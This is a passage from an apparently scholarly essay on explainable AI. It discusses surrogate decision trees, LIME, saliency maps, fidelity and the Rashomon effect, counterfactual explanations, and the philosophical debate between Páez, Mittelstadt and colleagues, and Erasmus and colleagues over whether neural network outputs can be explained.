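They measured fidelity by an F1 score that treated the forest's predictions as correct, and took the median over 20 random splits of the data. They plotted the diabetes results without stating the values. In the graph, their tree of 31 nodes (counting both tests and predictions) scores well above a rule list, which is a chain of if-then rules read from the top. Their trees also score above those from two older tree-building methods at every size. They gave scores for other data sets. A forest that predicted prostate cancer was mediocre, scoring 0.749 against the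 real outcomes, and the tree extracted from it was a fairly close copy, scoring 0.900 against the forest's predictions.

Forty-six graduate students with a background in machine learning completed the questionnaire. Each answered five questions about a 31-node tree, picked at random from those the algorithm had produced, and five similar questions about the rule list. One question asked whether, according to the tree, otherwise healthy patients over 50 who take no medication are at high risk. Another asked which group a hospital should choose for a programme to help smokers quit, if the aim was to reduce diabetes. The students did significantly better with the tree (p = 0.02), although it was much larger than the rule list.

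The widest reported gap between the rule list and the tree was on questions about conditions that make other conditions irrelevant. For patients aged 41 to 52 who take arthritis medication, only the first three lines of the rule list matter, and 65 percent of the students recognized this. On the matching question about the tree, 91 percent answered correctly.

These scores measure how well the students read the surrogates. The researchers told the students that the answers depended only on the structure of the model in front of them, so a student could get full marks by reading an unfaithful tree correctly. For four of the five questions, the researchers therefore checked separately whether the correct readings were also true of the forest. To check a what-if question, such as whether quitting would lower a smoker's risk, they took simulated smokers, changed "smoker" to "non-smoker" in their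 records, and checked whether the forest's average prediction fell. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four questions, and the rule list's matched on three. This is encouraging for the tree, but four questions are very few, and each was about a group's average rather than an individual patient.

The researchers also showed the tree to physicians, who noticed an odd branch. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it classified those with a fungal nail infection or one of several other unrelated diagnoses as low risk, though none of these conditions is known to protect against diabetes. One physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor in the past year, who might have advised them on reducing their risk. The data fitted this explanation, since among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous visit had a higher risk of diabetes than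 those with one.

A hospital that relied on the forest might have withdrawn preventive care from people because they had once had a nail infection. Ranking the forest's 384 features by overall influence would not have revealed the problem, because none of the features in that branch was among the top 40. The effect appears only within the subgroup that the tree picked out. The tree alone gave the researchers only grounds for suspicion, but they confirmed the same pattern in the forest and in the patient data.

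### LIME and saliency maps

A tree for a whole system has to be large or leave a lot out. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, avoided this trade-off by approximating a system only near one input. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), is "model-agnostic" because, like TREPAN, it works with any system that an analyst can run.

Suppose a classifier labels a message as being about atheism, and its user wants to know why. LIME first describes the message in terms that a person can understand, here as a list of the words it contains, even if the classifier uses something more complicated. It then makes thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple model to the results. For an input x, it looks for the model g that solves

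ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

G is a family of simple models, such as weighted sums. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. "Argmin" means that LIME picks the g for which the total is smallest. In the version that Ribeiro and his co-authors tested, Ω is zero for a model that uses up to K words and infinite for any other, so the user never has to read more than K weights. The other term is

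L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy in the classifier's own format, z′ is the same copy as a list of present and absent words, and the sum runs over all the copies. The factor πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D measures distance, gives less weight to copies further from the original. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37 and a copy at distance 2σ gets 0.02, so the analyst's choice of σ determines how large the neighbourhood is.

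In an invented example, the classifier gives a message containing the words "Posting" and "God" a 0.90 probability of being about atheism. The probability is 0.40 without "Posting", 0.85 without "God", and 0.35 without either. Starting at 0.35 and adding 0.50 for "Posting" and 0.05 for "God" reproduces all four values exactly. This shows the user that the classification depended almost entirely on "Posting".

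Ribeiro and colleagues found a real classifier that behaved much like this. It classified 94 percent of the test messages correctly, but LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and other words from the message headers. In the training data, 99 percent of the messages that contained "Posting" were about atheism, an accident of how the messages were collected. The researchers also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, and LIME showed that it relied on the snow in the background.

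To test fidelity, LIME's developers trained classifiers simple enough that they already knew which words mattered, at most ten for each prediction. On average, LIME recovered more than 90 percent of those words. This is stronger evidence than matching outputs, because it tests whether LIME finds the words the classifier used. But these classifiers could be understood without LIME, and the result may not carry over to opaque ones. The developers also noted that a weighted sum will fail if the system is highly nonlinear even close to the input x, and that no list of image patches can explain why a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro".

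Saliency maps also concern single outputs. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a kind that highlights the areas of an image that count for or against a given class, such as "dog". The method calculates how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the network's score for the class, and shows the pixels with the largest effects as brightest. These rates of change are the weights of a linear approximation to the network at that image, so a saliency map is closely related to a local surrogate. However, it requires access to the network's internals and involves no fitting. The map shows which parts of the image affect the score, but not what the network detects there. Páez cites a heat map for a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. Critics of such maps pointed out that even the hottest area contains both useful and useless information, and that a doctor has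 to guess which of it mattered.

Most of these methods are still in use. Páez's 2024 paper on toy surrogates names linear approximations, decision rules and decision trees as the most widely used simple surrogates for whole systems. It lists LIME among the current local methods, along with newer ones such as SHAP, which uses an idea from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs. It also warns that repeating the sampling can change a local explanation, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes sources of uncertainty in LIME. Work on tree and rule extraction also continues. *Proceed with Care* (2022), a book chapter on medical prediction, recommends decision trees like the one in the diabetes study, and *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) presents a new way to obtain rules from forests. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025)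 examines how outsiders can query someone else's model to copy it.

### What fidelity leaves open

Suppose that a black box has decided on 1,000 loan applications as follows:

| Applicants | Number | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 400 | 400 |
| High income, high debt | 200 | 100 |
| Low income, low debt | 100 | 50 |
| Low income, high debt | 300 | 0 |

An analyst proposes the surrogate "approve if debt is low". It matches the black box on all 400 applicants in the top row, 100 in the second, 50 in the third and all 300 in the last, for a total of 850. A colleague proposes "approve if income is high", which also matches on 850 applicants. Both surrogates have a fidelity of 85 percent.

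A woman with a high income and high debt asks whether paying off her debt would help. Paying it off would turn a refusal into an approval under the debt rule but make no difference under the income rule. We can't use fidelity to choose between the two surrogates.

The black box approved half of her group and refused the other half. If it refused her, paying off the debt would probably get her the loan, because it approved everyone with a high income and low debt. If it approved her, lower debt would change nothing. The income rule and the debt rule are therefore each wrong about 100 people in her group.

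Measuring fidelity more carefully would not break the tie. The rules "approve if income is high and debt is low" and "approve if income is high or debt is low" also match the black box on 850 applicants. No rule that uses only these income and debt categories can do better, because in two of the four groups they form, the black box approves half the applicants and rejects the other half. A better surrogate would need more information, such as exact amounts or home addresses, and would take longer to read.

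The choice of test inputs also affects the score. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* measures fidelity both on a test set and on inputs spread evenly over all possible values. If the analyst tested the loan rules on equal numbers from each group, and the black box approved the same proportions as before, the fidelity of all four rules would drop from 85 to 75 percent. Real applicants are better for estimating how often a surrogate will be wrong in practice. Evenly spread inputs are better for what-if questions, because a person who changes one fact about herself may end up in a group with few members.

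The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. The name refers to Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one killing. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, imagined two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the usual tests, but they give different pictures of how nature produced the data. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that the statisticians could not determine which model generated the data.

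Breiman's models described nature, and data about nature are often limited. An analyst with a black box can always run it again to get more data, which rules out some rival surrogates. Some rivals remain because requiring a surrogate to be short enough to read leaves several that fit equally well, as in the loan example.

Real surrogates have the same problem. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) reasoned that any defect in a target should show up in a tree that approximates it well enough. They trained ten forests to predict students' grades and extracted a tree from each. Gender appeared in seven of the trees. In the forests those seven trees came from, the predicted grades of male and female students differed by an average of 0.49 points out of 20. In the other three forests the average difference was 0.25 points, so their predictions also varied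 with gender, although their trees contained no test for it. An auditor who read only one of those three trees could easily have concluded that gender had no effect on the forest's predictions.

*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* distinguishes external fidelity, which is agreement between the surrogate's outputs and the target's, from internal fidelity, which is whether the surrogate reflects how the target reaches its outputs. According to the paper, no methods are designed specifically to assess the internal fidelity of rules extracted from forests. An analyst can still answer a particular what-if question by changing the debt on one application and running the black box again, much as the diabetes researchers did with groups of smokers. The applicant usually cannot run the black box herself, so if the bank gives her only the income rule, she has no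 way to find out that paying off her debt would have got her the loan.

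## The dispute of 2019 over models and explanations

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, argued that most XAI research produced tools for experts and did little for people affected by a system's decisions. Their main example of such tools was surrogate models. A loan applicant whom a bank has refused may want to know whether it treated her fairly, and what she could change to get a different answer next time. The people who built the bank's system are more likely to ask whether it works as they intended.

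They thought machine learning researchers had taken over the word "explanation" without finding out what it meant to anyone else. Philosophers, psychologists and social scientists had long studied how people explain things, and XAI researchers hardly used their work. When the computer scientist Tim Miller and two colleagues checked a reading list of XAI papers in 2017, they found that none drew on social science research about explanation.

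### Approximations as scientific models

An everyday explanation answers a question about why a particular thing happened. A full scientific explanation would give the general laws or the whole chain of causes behind it. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, people who ask for explanations of AI systems want the everyday kind, but they usually get an approximation that works like a scientific model.

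Their example of such a model is Newtonian physics. Schools teach it first and engineers use it every day, although it fails at very large and very small scales. Satellite navigation would be too inaccurate without corrections from general relativity. Physicists can use Newton's theory safely because they know where it fails. Someone who took it for a complete account of motion would sooner or later make a mistake.

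The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished three kinds of analogy between a model and its target. A positive analogy is a property they are known to share, a negative analogy is one on which they are known to differ, and a neutral analogy is one that nobody has checked. The invented credit tree agreed with its network on 920 of 1,000 applicants. Those matching verdicts are a positive analogy, and the 80 mismatches are a negative one. Nobody has checked whether the network uses income, as the tree does, so that property is a neutral analogy.

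A loan officer who receives only the tree cannot sort its properties in this way. Mittelstadt and colleagues held that nobody should trust an approximation without knowing where it is accurate, where it fails and where its behaviour is uncertain. They complained that XAI researchers generally avoided testing approximations and describing the domain of each, meaning the range of inputs over which it holds.

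The domain is hard to describe partly because the analyst's own choices help to create it. LIME, the local method described earlier, measures a word's importance by deleting it. An analyst cannot delete the salary from a loan application, because the system only accepts applications with a valid salary, so she has to substitute a different one, and it is unclear which one to use. If she replaces parts of an image with plain grey, pixels that were already grey will seem to have no effect. If she compares the image with a blurred copy, the system will seem to use only fine texture and ignore colour. Each comparison gives a different account of the same system, so a reader who does not know which one the analyst used may draw the wrong conclusion.

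Some errors come from the form of the surrogate. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an example from Miller in which someone hears that a creature has six legs and four wings and concludes that it is a bee. If she is told that it has three wings, she will still think it is a bee, but one that has lost a wing. If she is told that it has two, she may decide it is a fly. She will think it is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. A linear surrogate has to give the number of wings a single weight, and no single weight describes how she uses that number. An analyst can make the surrogate more accurate by covering fewer cases, which makes it less general, or by making it more complicated, which makes it harder to understand.

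### Contrastive explanations

Mittelstadt and colleagues drew on Miller's review of research on how people explain things. Miller found that everyday explanations are contrastive, since people ask why one thing happened rather than another that they expected. They are selective, because people pick out one or two causes from many. They are also social, since the person explaining adjusts what she says to what the listener already believes and wants to know. A decision tree for a whole credit network does not give an applicant an explanation of this kind, although she might be able to construct one from it.

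The alternative they favoured is to look for a similar case that the system would have treated differently. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed a way to do this, called counterfactual explanation. For an applicant x, the method searches for altered data c that solves

arg min over c, max over λ: λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

Here f is the black box, T is the output the applicant wanted, and d measures how far the altered data are from the real data, x. The number λ sets the penalty for missing T. Maximizing over λ makes this penalty so large that the search has to find data that produce T, and among those it selects the data closest to x.

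Suppose the bank lends to people whose estimated probability of repaying is at least 0.60. An applicant who earns 30,000 and owes 12,000 gets 0.45. The network would give her 0.60 if she owed 7,000, or if she earned 38,000. If d counts each thousand as one unit, the distances are 5 and 8, so the method reports that she would have got the loan with debts of 7,000. This statement is exactly true of the network, and it involves no approximate model whose fidelity would need checking.

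But the statement depends on d. If d measures changes as a proportion of her present figures, cutting her debts is a change of 42 percent and raising her income a change of 27 percent, so the method selects the raise in income. In his 2024 paper on toy surrogates, Páez objects that nobody has a principled way to choose the measure. Mittelstadt and colleagues raise the related worry that a single alternative case may be irrelevant to what the applicant wanted to know.

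They also worried about who chooses the contrast. A bank could report whichever contrast makes its decision look most reasonable, or mention a postcode that stands in for something the law forbids it to consider. They therefore wanted explanations to be part of a conversation in which the applicant can question and dispute the decision, and they asked what records a system would have to keep to make that possible. XAI researchers had so far paid little attention to this.

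### Páez's reply

Páez published his reply later that year. He summarizes his opponents as saying that XAI should not focus on surrogates, because surrogates are like scientific models and therefore unlike the explanations that philosophers and psychologists study. He writes that his own view is "exactly the opposite."

Páez's summary correctly reports their main recommendation, that the field's attention must shift to interactive methods, but it leaves out how much they concede. They say that a surrogate can offer "more information than an explanation of a single decision or event" when a user understands its limits, because she can use it to answer her own what-if questions. They compare such a model to a do-it-yourself kit for explanations. At one point they describe scientific models as partial causal explanations, and they conclude that reliable approximations and reliable contrastive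 methods are both needed. Páez himself quotes the remark about more information a few pages after his summary, as support for his own position.

So both sides think that a surrogate can help someone who knows its limits. Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that the people affected by a decision will often be in that position. Páez thinks that researchers should design surrogates so that they are. The philosophical disagreement is about whether the resemblance to scientific models is a shortcoming, and his argument that it is an advantage runs roughly as follows:

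1. A scientific explanation must be true.
2. Opacity blocks access to the truths that an explanation of a black box's outputs would require.
3. The people who deal with black boxes differ in their knowledge and interests, and most will never become experts.
4. Trust in a system requires more than an explanation of what it does.
5. People can understand things without having explanations of them, and scientific models, which are not literally true, provide objective understanding.
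6. XAI should therefore aim at objective understanding and pursue it through surrogate models.

The truth condition is the traditional one. Páez adds that whether a theory of explanation requires causes, laws or probabilities, it assumes that researchers can find out what they are, and he denies that they can for a deep neural network. They can truthfully describe its general design and purpose, but this does not explain why it refused a particular applicant. Chance affects data selection, training and evaluation, and nobody can trace the network's successes and failures to particular causal paths through its hidden layers. He concludes that what XAI researchers call explanations have almost nothing in common with scientific explanations, and that the word will lose its definite meaning if they use it for anything that makes a system easier to understand.

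The remark about audiences rests on a contrast with science. A physics student is supposed to become an expert eventually and master the best explanations in the field, but a doctor or parole officer who uses a black box is not expected to become a computer scientist, so a model that helps a developer may be useless to them. Páez points out that trusting an output means deciding to act on it. Two doctors with the same evidence about a system and the same understanding of how it works may reasonably make different decisions if one is more averse to risk.

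These two premises support the conclusion less than the others do. Users differ in what they can understand, just as they differ in which explanations they can follow, and understanding a system, like having an explanation of it, does not guarantee that they will trust it. Both premises are good reasons to study users, but someone who thought that black boxes have true explanations could accept them and try to write those explanations for different readers. The case for giving up explanation therefore depends on the claim that opacity blocks access to the truth.

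Páez relies on Lipton's cases and the work on idealized models discussed earlier, including Elgin's, to support the claim that people can understand without explanations. He also mentions learning by manipulation. Someone who moves a lever and watches the other parts of a machine begins to understand it before she can describe it. Right after disagreeing with Mittelstadt's group, he states his thesis about surrogates, that scientific models offer an indirect path to objective understanding. In the footnote mentioned earlier, he contrasts this with direct understanding, which would be "factive, based on a literal description of the explanatory elements involved".

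Páez holds that simplicity alone does not qualify a surrogate, and he sets three conditions. The surrogate must fit the black box accurately and reliably enough, its users must have enough information about its limitations, and its intended audience must be able to understand it. The second condition comes almost directly from Mittelstadt and colleagues, whom he quotes on the need to know where an approximation breaks down. The third has to be tested by experiment, and he complains that there were very few experiments. In a large survey of XAI methods, he found none whose developers had properly tested how long people need to understand a surrogate.

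### Why understanding a decision requires some understanding of the model

The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her. A surrogate for the whole system, such as a tree, seems to answer a different question, because it describes how the network treats everyone. Páez replies that understanding-why is objectual understanding on a local scale, a view he takes from the philosopher Stephen Grimm.

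Páez imagines someone who has often heard on the news that greenhouse gases are warming the earth but has never thought about how. This person knows why the earth is warming but doesn't understand why. They could not say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after a volcanic eruption as large as Krakatoa's in 1883. To answer, they would need to know something about the atmosphere's structure and chemistry. Páez argues that, in the same way, someone who understands a refusal must be able to say what the system would have done with different data, which requires some grasp of the system.

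Most epistemologists think that understanding-why must be factive, even if objectual understanding need not be. If they are right, understanding-why cannot simply be a local form of objectual understanding, and a false surrogate could not help an applicant understand why the bank refused her. Páez answers Pritchard's example of the burned house with his own of the bridge engineer, both described earlier, and adds an economist who explains a sudden rise in inflation with a model that cannot be literally true. He thinks that nobody can list all the relevant causes in machine learning either, and that a surrogate's falsehood therefore does not disqualify it.

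Both halves of this argument prove less than he needs. The engineer still has to be right about why the bridge fell. If an applicant learns from a tree that the bank refused her because of her income, but the network used her address, she is like the homeowner who blames vandals for a fire that faulty wiring caused. The bridge example supports only surrogates whose errors, like those of Newtonian physics applied to bridges, are too small to change the answer.

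Understanding-why also depends less on objectual understanding than it seems to. Páez concludes that surrogates are necessary for understanding individual decisions. But the engineer mentioned earlier, who traced a refusal to a typing error, can say what would have happened with the correct figure while knowing very little about the rest of the network. The argument implies only that he needs some understanding of how the system behaves in cases like this one, which a local method might supply.

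### Functional and mechanistic understanding

Páez rejects this possibility because he thinks local methods provide a different and more limited kind of understanding. He takes from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld the distinction between mechanistic understanding, which concerns parts, processes and immediate causes, and functional understanding, which concerns functions, goals and purposes. For example, the mechanistic explanation of why an alarm clock beeps is that a circuit has connected its buzzer to the power supply, while the functional explanation is that its owner set it to wake her up.

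People can have functional understanding while knowing nothing about the mechanism. Psychologists have found some evidence that it takes less mental effort than mechanistic understanding and that people often prefer it. It also makes them more willing to generalize from one thing to others with the same function. Páez infers that functional understanding of a black box would make its users more willing to assume that similar inputs will get similar outputs. He holds that LIME and saliency maps provide this kind of understanding, since they show how outputs vary with inputs and disregard the computation in between. He equates a mechanistic understanding of a decision with local objectual understanding of the model.

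Settling for functional understanding, he says, means trusting the black box as one would trust an oracle. He has three practical objections. First, a system that was reliable on past data may fail when conditions change, a problem called dataset shift, and users cannot foresee this from its record of accuracy. Second, methods that aim at functional understanding are more likely to be tailored to users' expectations, and so to oversimplify. Third, when an unexpected output harms someone, a court cannot assign blame if it knows only how often the system was right before. He makes an exception for cases such as film recommendations, where little depends on the result and looking for a mechanism is not worth the effort.

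"Functional" has two senses in the argument. The alarm clock's function is its purpose. When computer scientists call a method functional, they mean that it describes how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, as a mathematical function does. Páez combines the two senses when he says that functional understanding of a black box would cover both its purpose and the relation between its features and its decisions. LIME's weights do not describe purposes, so the psychological findings about goals and purposes may not apply to people who read them.

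His practical objections are mostly about knowing only a system's past accuracy, and LIME gives its users more than that. Anyone who saw from LIME that the classifier for wolves and huskies relied on snow would know that it was likely to fail on pictures of huskies in snow. Functional methods are supposed to be unable to give this kind of warning about changed conditions.

### Does opacity block access to the truth?

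Anyone with the right file can read every weight in a network. An invented example with two neurons shows how much follows from this. Let i be an applicant's income and d her debts, both in tens of thousands. The network computes

h₁ = max(0, i − 2d)
h₂ = max(0, d − 1)
score = h₁ − h₂

and the bank lends if the score is above zero. An applicant who earns 30,000 and owes 20,000 has i = 3 and d = 2. Then h₁ is 0, because 3 − 4 is negative, h₂ is 1, and her score is −1. The bank refuses her. With debts of 10,000, h₁ would be 1, h₂ would be 0 and the score 1, so she would get the loan. Every step of this is true, and it answers her what-if question.

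A computer could print the same sort of derivation for the credit network with 3,050 weights. It would be just as true but far too long to follow. Páez (2019) seems to allow for this, because he says that examining all the weights, the structure and the training data would still not let us understand a network's decisions. This is a claim about comprehension, so it doesn't show that nobody can have the truth about those decisions.

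The appeal to chance does not help much either. Random choices during training affect which weights the network ends up with, but a finished credit network normally gives the same applicant the same score every time. Páez himself says in a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, that a trained network "does not behave stochastically". There he argues instead that the truth is out of reach because nobody can verify which weights a network is using, citing what statisticians call the identifiability problem. In the example above, the two neurons could be swapped, along with all their weights, and every score would stay the same. Larger networks have an enormous number of equivalent versions.

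It follows that outputs alone cannot reveal the weights. But the bank has the file containing the weights, so it does not have to infer them. The applicant lacks the file and cannot learn the weights unless the bank publishes it. Páez has a better argument in the same chapter, close to Duede's, that even someone who could see every weight would not know how to interpret it in terms of the original inputs.

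The premise should therefore be that opacity keeps people from understanding the true account, whether or not they can obtain it. This revised premise still gives XAI a reason to build surrogates, since a loan officer can't use an account that nobody can follow, but it no longer supports the stronger conclusion that a true explanation of a network's output is impossible in principle. Whether researchers can identify the few steps that mattered in a long computation, and describe them truthfully, depends on their methods.

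### What makes the understanding objective

Páez says he does not want a purely subjective notion of explanation, and he requires models to be objective even though they are not accurate. He doesn't say exactly what makes them objective. He thinks that how closely a model should fit its target is a pragmatic question, but under a pragmatic standard alone, a bank could decide that any decision tree serves its purposes if it keeps applicants from complaining.

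The two loan rules described earlier show what is missing. They matched the black box equally often but disagreed about whether a woman with a high income and high debts would gain by paying off her debts. If the bank has refused her and she reads only the income rule, she may feel sure that her debts do not matter. She is mistaken, because the black box approves everyone with a high income and low debts. If facts about the black box can make her belief false, the surrogate has to get something right about the black box.

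The condition about stated limits can supply this. The credit tree alone is a false description of the network. But suppose it comes with a note that its verdicts matched the network's for 92 percent of last year's applicants, and that nobody has tested whether the network uses the same factors. The tree and the note together make a true claim. A loan officer who believes only that claim learns something about the network without believing anything false, even though the tree does not literally describe the network.

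The footnote on direct understanding obscures this because it joins two requirements, that understanding be factive and that it rest on a literal description. A passenger with a subway map can meet the first without the second, since the map distorts the layout of the tunnels but gives true beliefs about where to change trains. If indirect understanding means this, Páez has shown that XAI can do without literal descriptions, and he did not need to give up factivity to show it. A defender of factivity such as Strevens could agree with him.

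The drawback is that understanding now extends only as far as the stated limits. The loan officer knows from the note that the tree is wrong for 8 percent of applicants, but not which ones, so she still cannot say whether it gives the right reason for the applicant in front of her. Mittelstadt and colleagues originally complained about this problem, and a surrogate with a single fidelity score does not solve it.

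### Surrogates are functional too

The harder problem for Páez is that his objection to functional methods seems to apply to his own remedy. TREPAN and the later method from the diabetes study both build a tree using only the target's outputs. The tree contains inputs, outputs and the tests that connect them, and none of its branches represents a neuron or a layer. If mechanistic understanding is about parts and processes, studying the tree does not provide a mechanistic understanding of the network.

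The difficulty is clear from LIME, which also fits a simple model to outputs. The difference between LIME's weighted sum and a global tree is how many inputs each is supposed to cover, and it is hard to see how covering more inputs could turn a functional account into a mechanistic one.

More recent writers draw the distinction differently. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, say that purely model-neutral methods are best suited to providing functional understanding of a model. Extracting a tree from outputs is one such method. Oh and Jin ask whether scientists can learn about nature from explanations of accurate networks, and they argue that a network can track a phenomenon perfectly without sharing its structure. The same reasoning applies to a surrogate model, which could agree with a network on every input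 and still reach its outputs in an entirely different way.

The objections about changed conditions and legal blame are also weak reasons to prefer surrogates. A court usually wants to know about an output that nobody expected, and a short tree is most likely to differ from its network in unusual cases. If the tree classifies an applicant as low risk but the network classified the same applicant as high risk, the tree cannot explain the network's output to the court.

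Páez's remaining argument for putting surrogates first is that people who change an input and watch the output are not really reasoning counterfactually. They only generalize from a few trials, he says, whereas genuine counterfactual reasoning draws on knowledge of how the model works. A surrogate tree fitted to thousands of outputs rests on much more data than a few trials, but it is still a generalization from outputs. For any single what-if question, running the black box again gives the correct answer, while the tree may not. The tree is better for cases that nobody has tried, or for people who cannot run the black box.

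By 2024 Páez had largely accepted the point. He now says that a simple surrogate and its target are related entirely at the computational level. This is one of three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982. The computational level concerns what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level the steps it follows, and the implementation level the physical machinery. For example, two people who multiply 12 by 15 may both get 180 but differ at the algorithmic level, because one adds up fifteen twelves and the other uses long multiplication. We can learn about a network's result from a surrogate that matches it, but Páez says surrogates are inadequate for developers who want to intervene at the other two levels.

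This makes his position consistent, but it reverses part of the 2019 argument. In 2019 he treated functional understanding as a lesser kind and said that XAI researchers should not be satisfied with it. He now says that local methods fall short because they give users too little functional information about the system as a whole, and that surrogates supply it. He also now describes understanding as the ability to use and manipulate a system successfully, which does not require knowing its internal steps.

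On the revised view, a surrogate and a counterfactual explanation both describe what the black box does with its inputs. The counterfactual is exact but covers only one alternative case. An applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with debts of 7,000 cannot tell whether this would still hold if she changed jobs and earned less. She might be able to find out from a surrogate, if someone has checked it for people in her situation.

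## Whether theories of scientific explanation apply to neural networks, since 2021

Páez argued in 2019 that nobody can explain the outputs of an opaque model, because opacity blocks access to the truths that an explanation needs. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher replied in *What is Interpretability?* (published online in November 2020 and in print in 2021) that neural networks are as explainable as anything else scientists study. They argued that people who call networks unexplainable have confused explaining a network with understanding it. In their view, the explanations exist, but hardly anyone can follow them.

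### Complexity and explainability

Their main claim, which they call the indefeasibility thesis, is that a phenomenon remains just as explainable however complicated its explanation becomes. Suppose a steel bearing rolls across a table because someone has put a magnet near it. The short explanation cites the magnet and the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals. A physicist could replace that law with several more detailed ones, and add the friction of the table and the starting distance. The longer argument is harder to understand, but its conclusion still follows from true laws and facts, so it explains the movement if the short one does.

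Erasmus and colleagues accept that complexity and irrelevant material can make an explanation worse, but their thesis concerns whether something is an explanation at all. Philosophers have long discussed the example of "hexed" salt, which dissolves in water after someone has cast a spell on it. Mentioning the spell makes an explanation of why the salt dissolved worse, but the deduction still holds. Claiming that only hexed salt dissolves would make the explanation fail, because that claim is false.

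They then separate explanation from understanding. To understand something, a person must have an explanation of it and meet a further condition that depends partly on the person, such as grasping the explanation. Students can therefore explain things they do not yet understand. The first condition implies that nobody understands what they cannot explain, which is the opposite of what Páez took from Lipton. If networks had no explanations, a surrogate could not provide any understanding of them.

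### Four accounts and a mammogram classifier

Their test case is a network that classifies the density of breast tissue, which is a risk factor for cancer. Researchers trained it on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on another 8,977. It agreed with expert assessments in 77 percent of the test cases when it had to choose among four categories, and in 87 percent when it only had to tell dense tissue from non-dense. It has 18 layers. Erasmus and colleagues sketch how four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science would apply to it:

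| Account | What does the explaining | Ordinary example | Application to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Laws and particular facts that entail the event | A magnet moves a steel bearing | The weights, the architecture and the pixel values entail the classification |
| Inductive-statistical | Statistical laws and facts that make the event probable | A mutated BRCA1 gene raises a patient's risk of breast cancer | The training procedure and the training images make accurate outputs probable |
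| Causal-mechanical | Physical processes and their interactions | Two sound waves cancel each other out | Signals travel between neurons and combine there |
| New mechanist | Parts and activities that regularly produce the phenomenon | Ribosomes and RNA build a protein | Neurons and layers turn an image into a classification |

The argument depends mostly on the first account, which Hempel and Oppenheim proposed in 1948. On this account, a person explains why the classifier classified an image as dense by listing every weight and connection, along with the numbers that represent the image, and then calculating the result. The last premise is the rule that the network assigns an image to the most probable class.

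### A derivation small enough to check

An invented network shows what such an explanation contains. A bank's network has two inputs: x₁ is the number of whole years an applicant has spent in her current job, and x₂ is the number of loans she already has. There are two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 2)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
output = 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

ReLU is a common activation function that leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. The bank approves the loan if the output is above 0.

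For an applicant with one year in her job and two loans, h₁ = ReLU(1) = 1 and h₂ = ReLU(1) = 1. The output is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the bank approves. If she had three loans, h₁ would be ReLU(0) = 0, h₂ would be ReLU(2) = 2 and the output would be −2.5, so the bank would refuse.

Every step of this derivation is true and the verdict follows, but it leaves out the most useful fact about the network, which is that only the difference between the two inputs matters. The output is positive exactly when x₂ − x₁ is less than 7/6. Since both inputs are whole numbers, the bank approves whenever an applicant's loans exceed her years in the job by no more than one. Someone who knows this rule can predict the verdict on any applicant without using the formulas. The rule follows from the formulas, but someone who only checked the arithmetic for one applicant would probably miss it.

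If a network has a billion weights, a derivation of one output that uses each weight once would take a reader almost 32 years, at one multiplication per second without a break. She would then have a true account of that output, but she would not know which steps had mattered, what the intermediate numbers stood for, or what the network would output for the next applicant.

She also could not easily find a short rule by algebra. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off for a given input, and the formula for the output depends on which neurons are on. The loan network's two neurons produce only three combinations, which are all easy to check. The credit network described earlier, with two layers of fifty neurons, would have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) conceivable combinations if it used ReLU. Most of them never occur, but far too many do for anyone to check by hand.

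Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, compare the history of XAI with that of the philosophy of explanation, and see a move from deductive to statistical models in both. Early expert systems were deductive. MYCIN, which helped doctors choose treatments for infections, applied explicit rules and could show a doctor the reasoning behind its advice. A derivation from a network's weights is also deductive, but it differs from MYCIN's reasoning in more than length. A doctor could dispute MYCIN's premises one at a time because they were about infections and drugs, but nobody can dispute a single weight in this way because it isn't a claim about medicine.

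### Interpretation as a second explanation

Erasmus and colleagues agree that a full derivation is useless to most people, and they think XAI's role is to address this. They define interpretation as something done to an explanation to produce another, more understandable one. Going from the loan network's formulas to the rule about loans and years is an interpretation in this sense.

They classify interpretations by how the new explanation relates to the old one. A local interpretation covers fewer cases. For example, if a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number, the function |x| describes all its outputs, while the simpler function x describes only its outputs for positive numbers. An approximate interpretation replaces the network with a surrogate, a model that gives similar outputs. A decision tree can approximate a network to any desired accuracy, but trees that closely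 approximate useful networks tend to be very large. An isomorphic interpretation replaces the old model with an equivalent one in a more familiar form.

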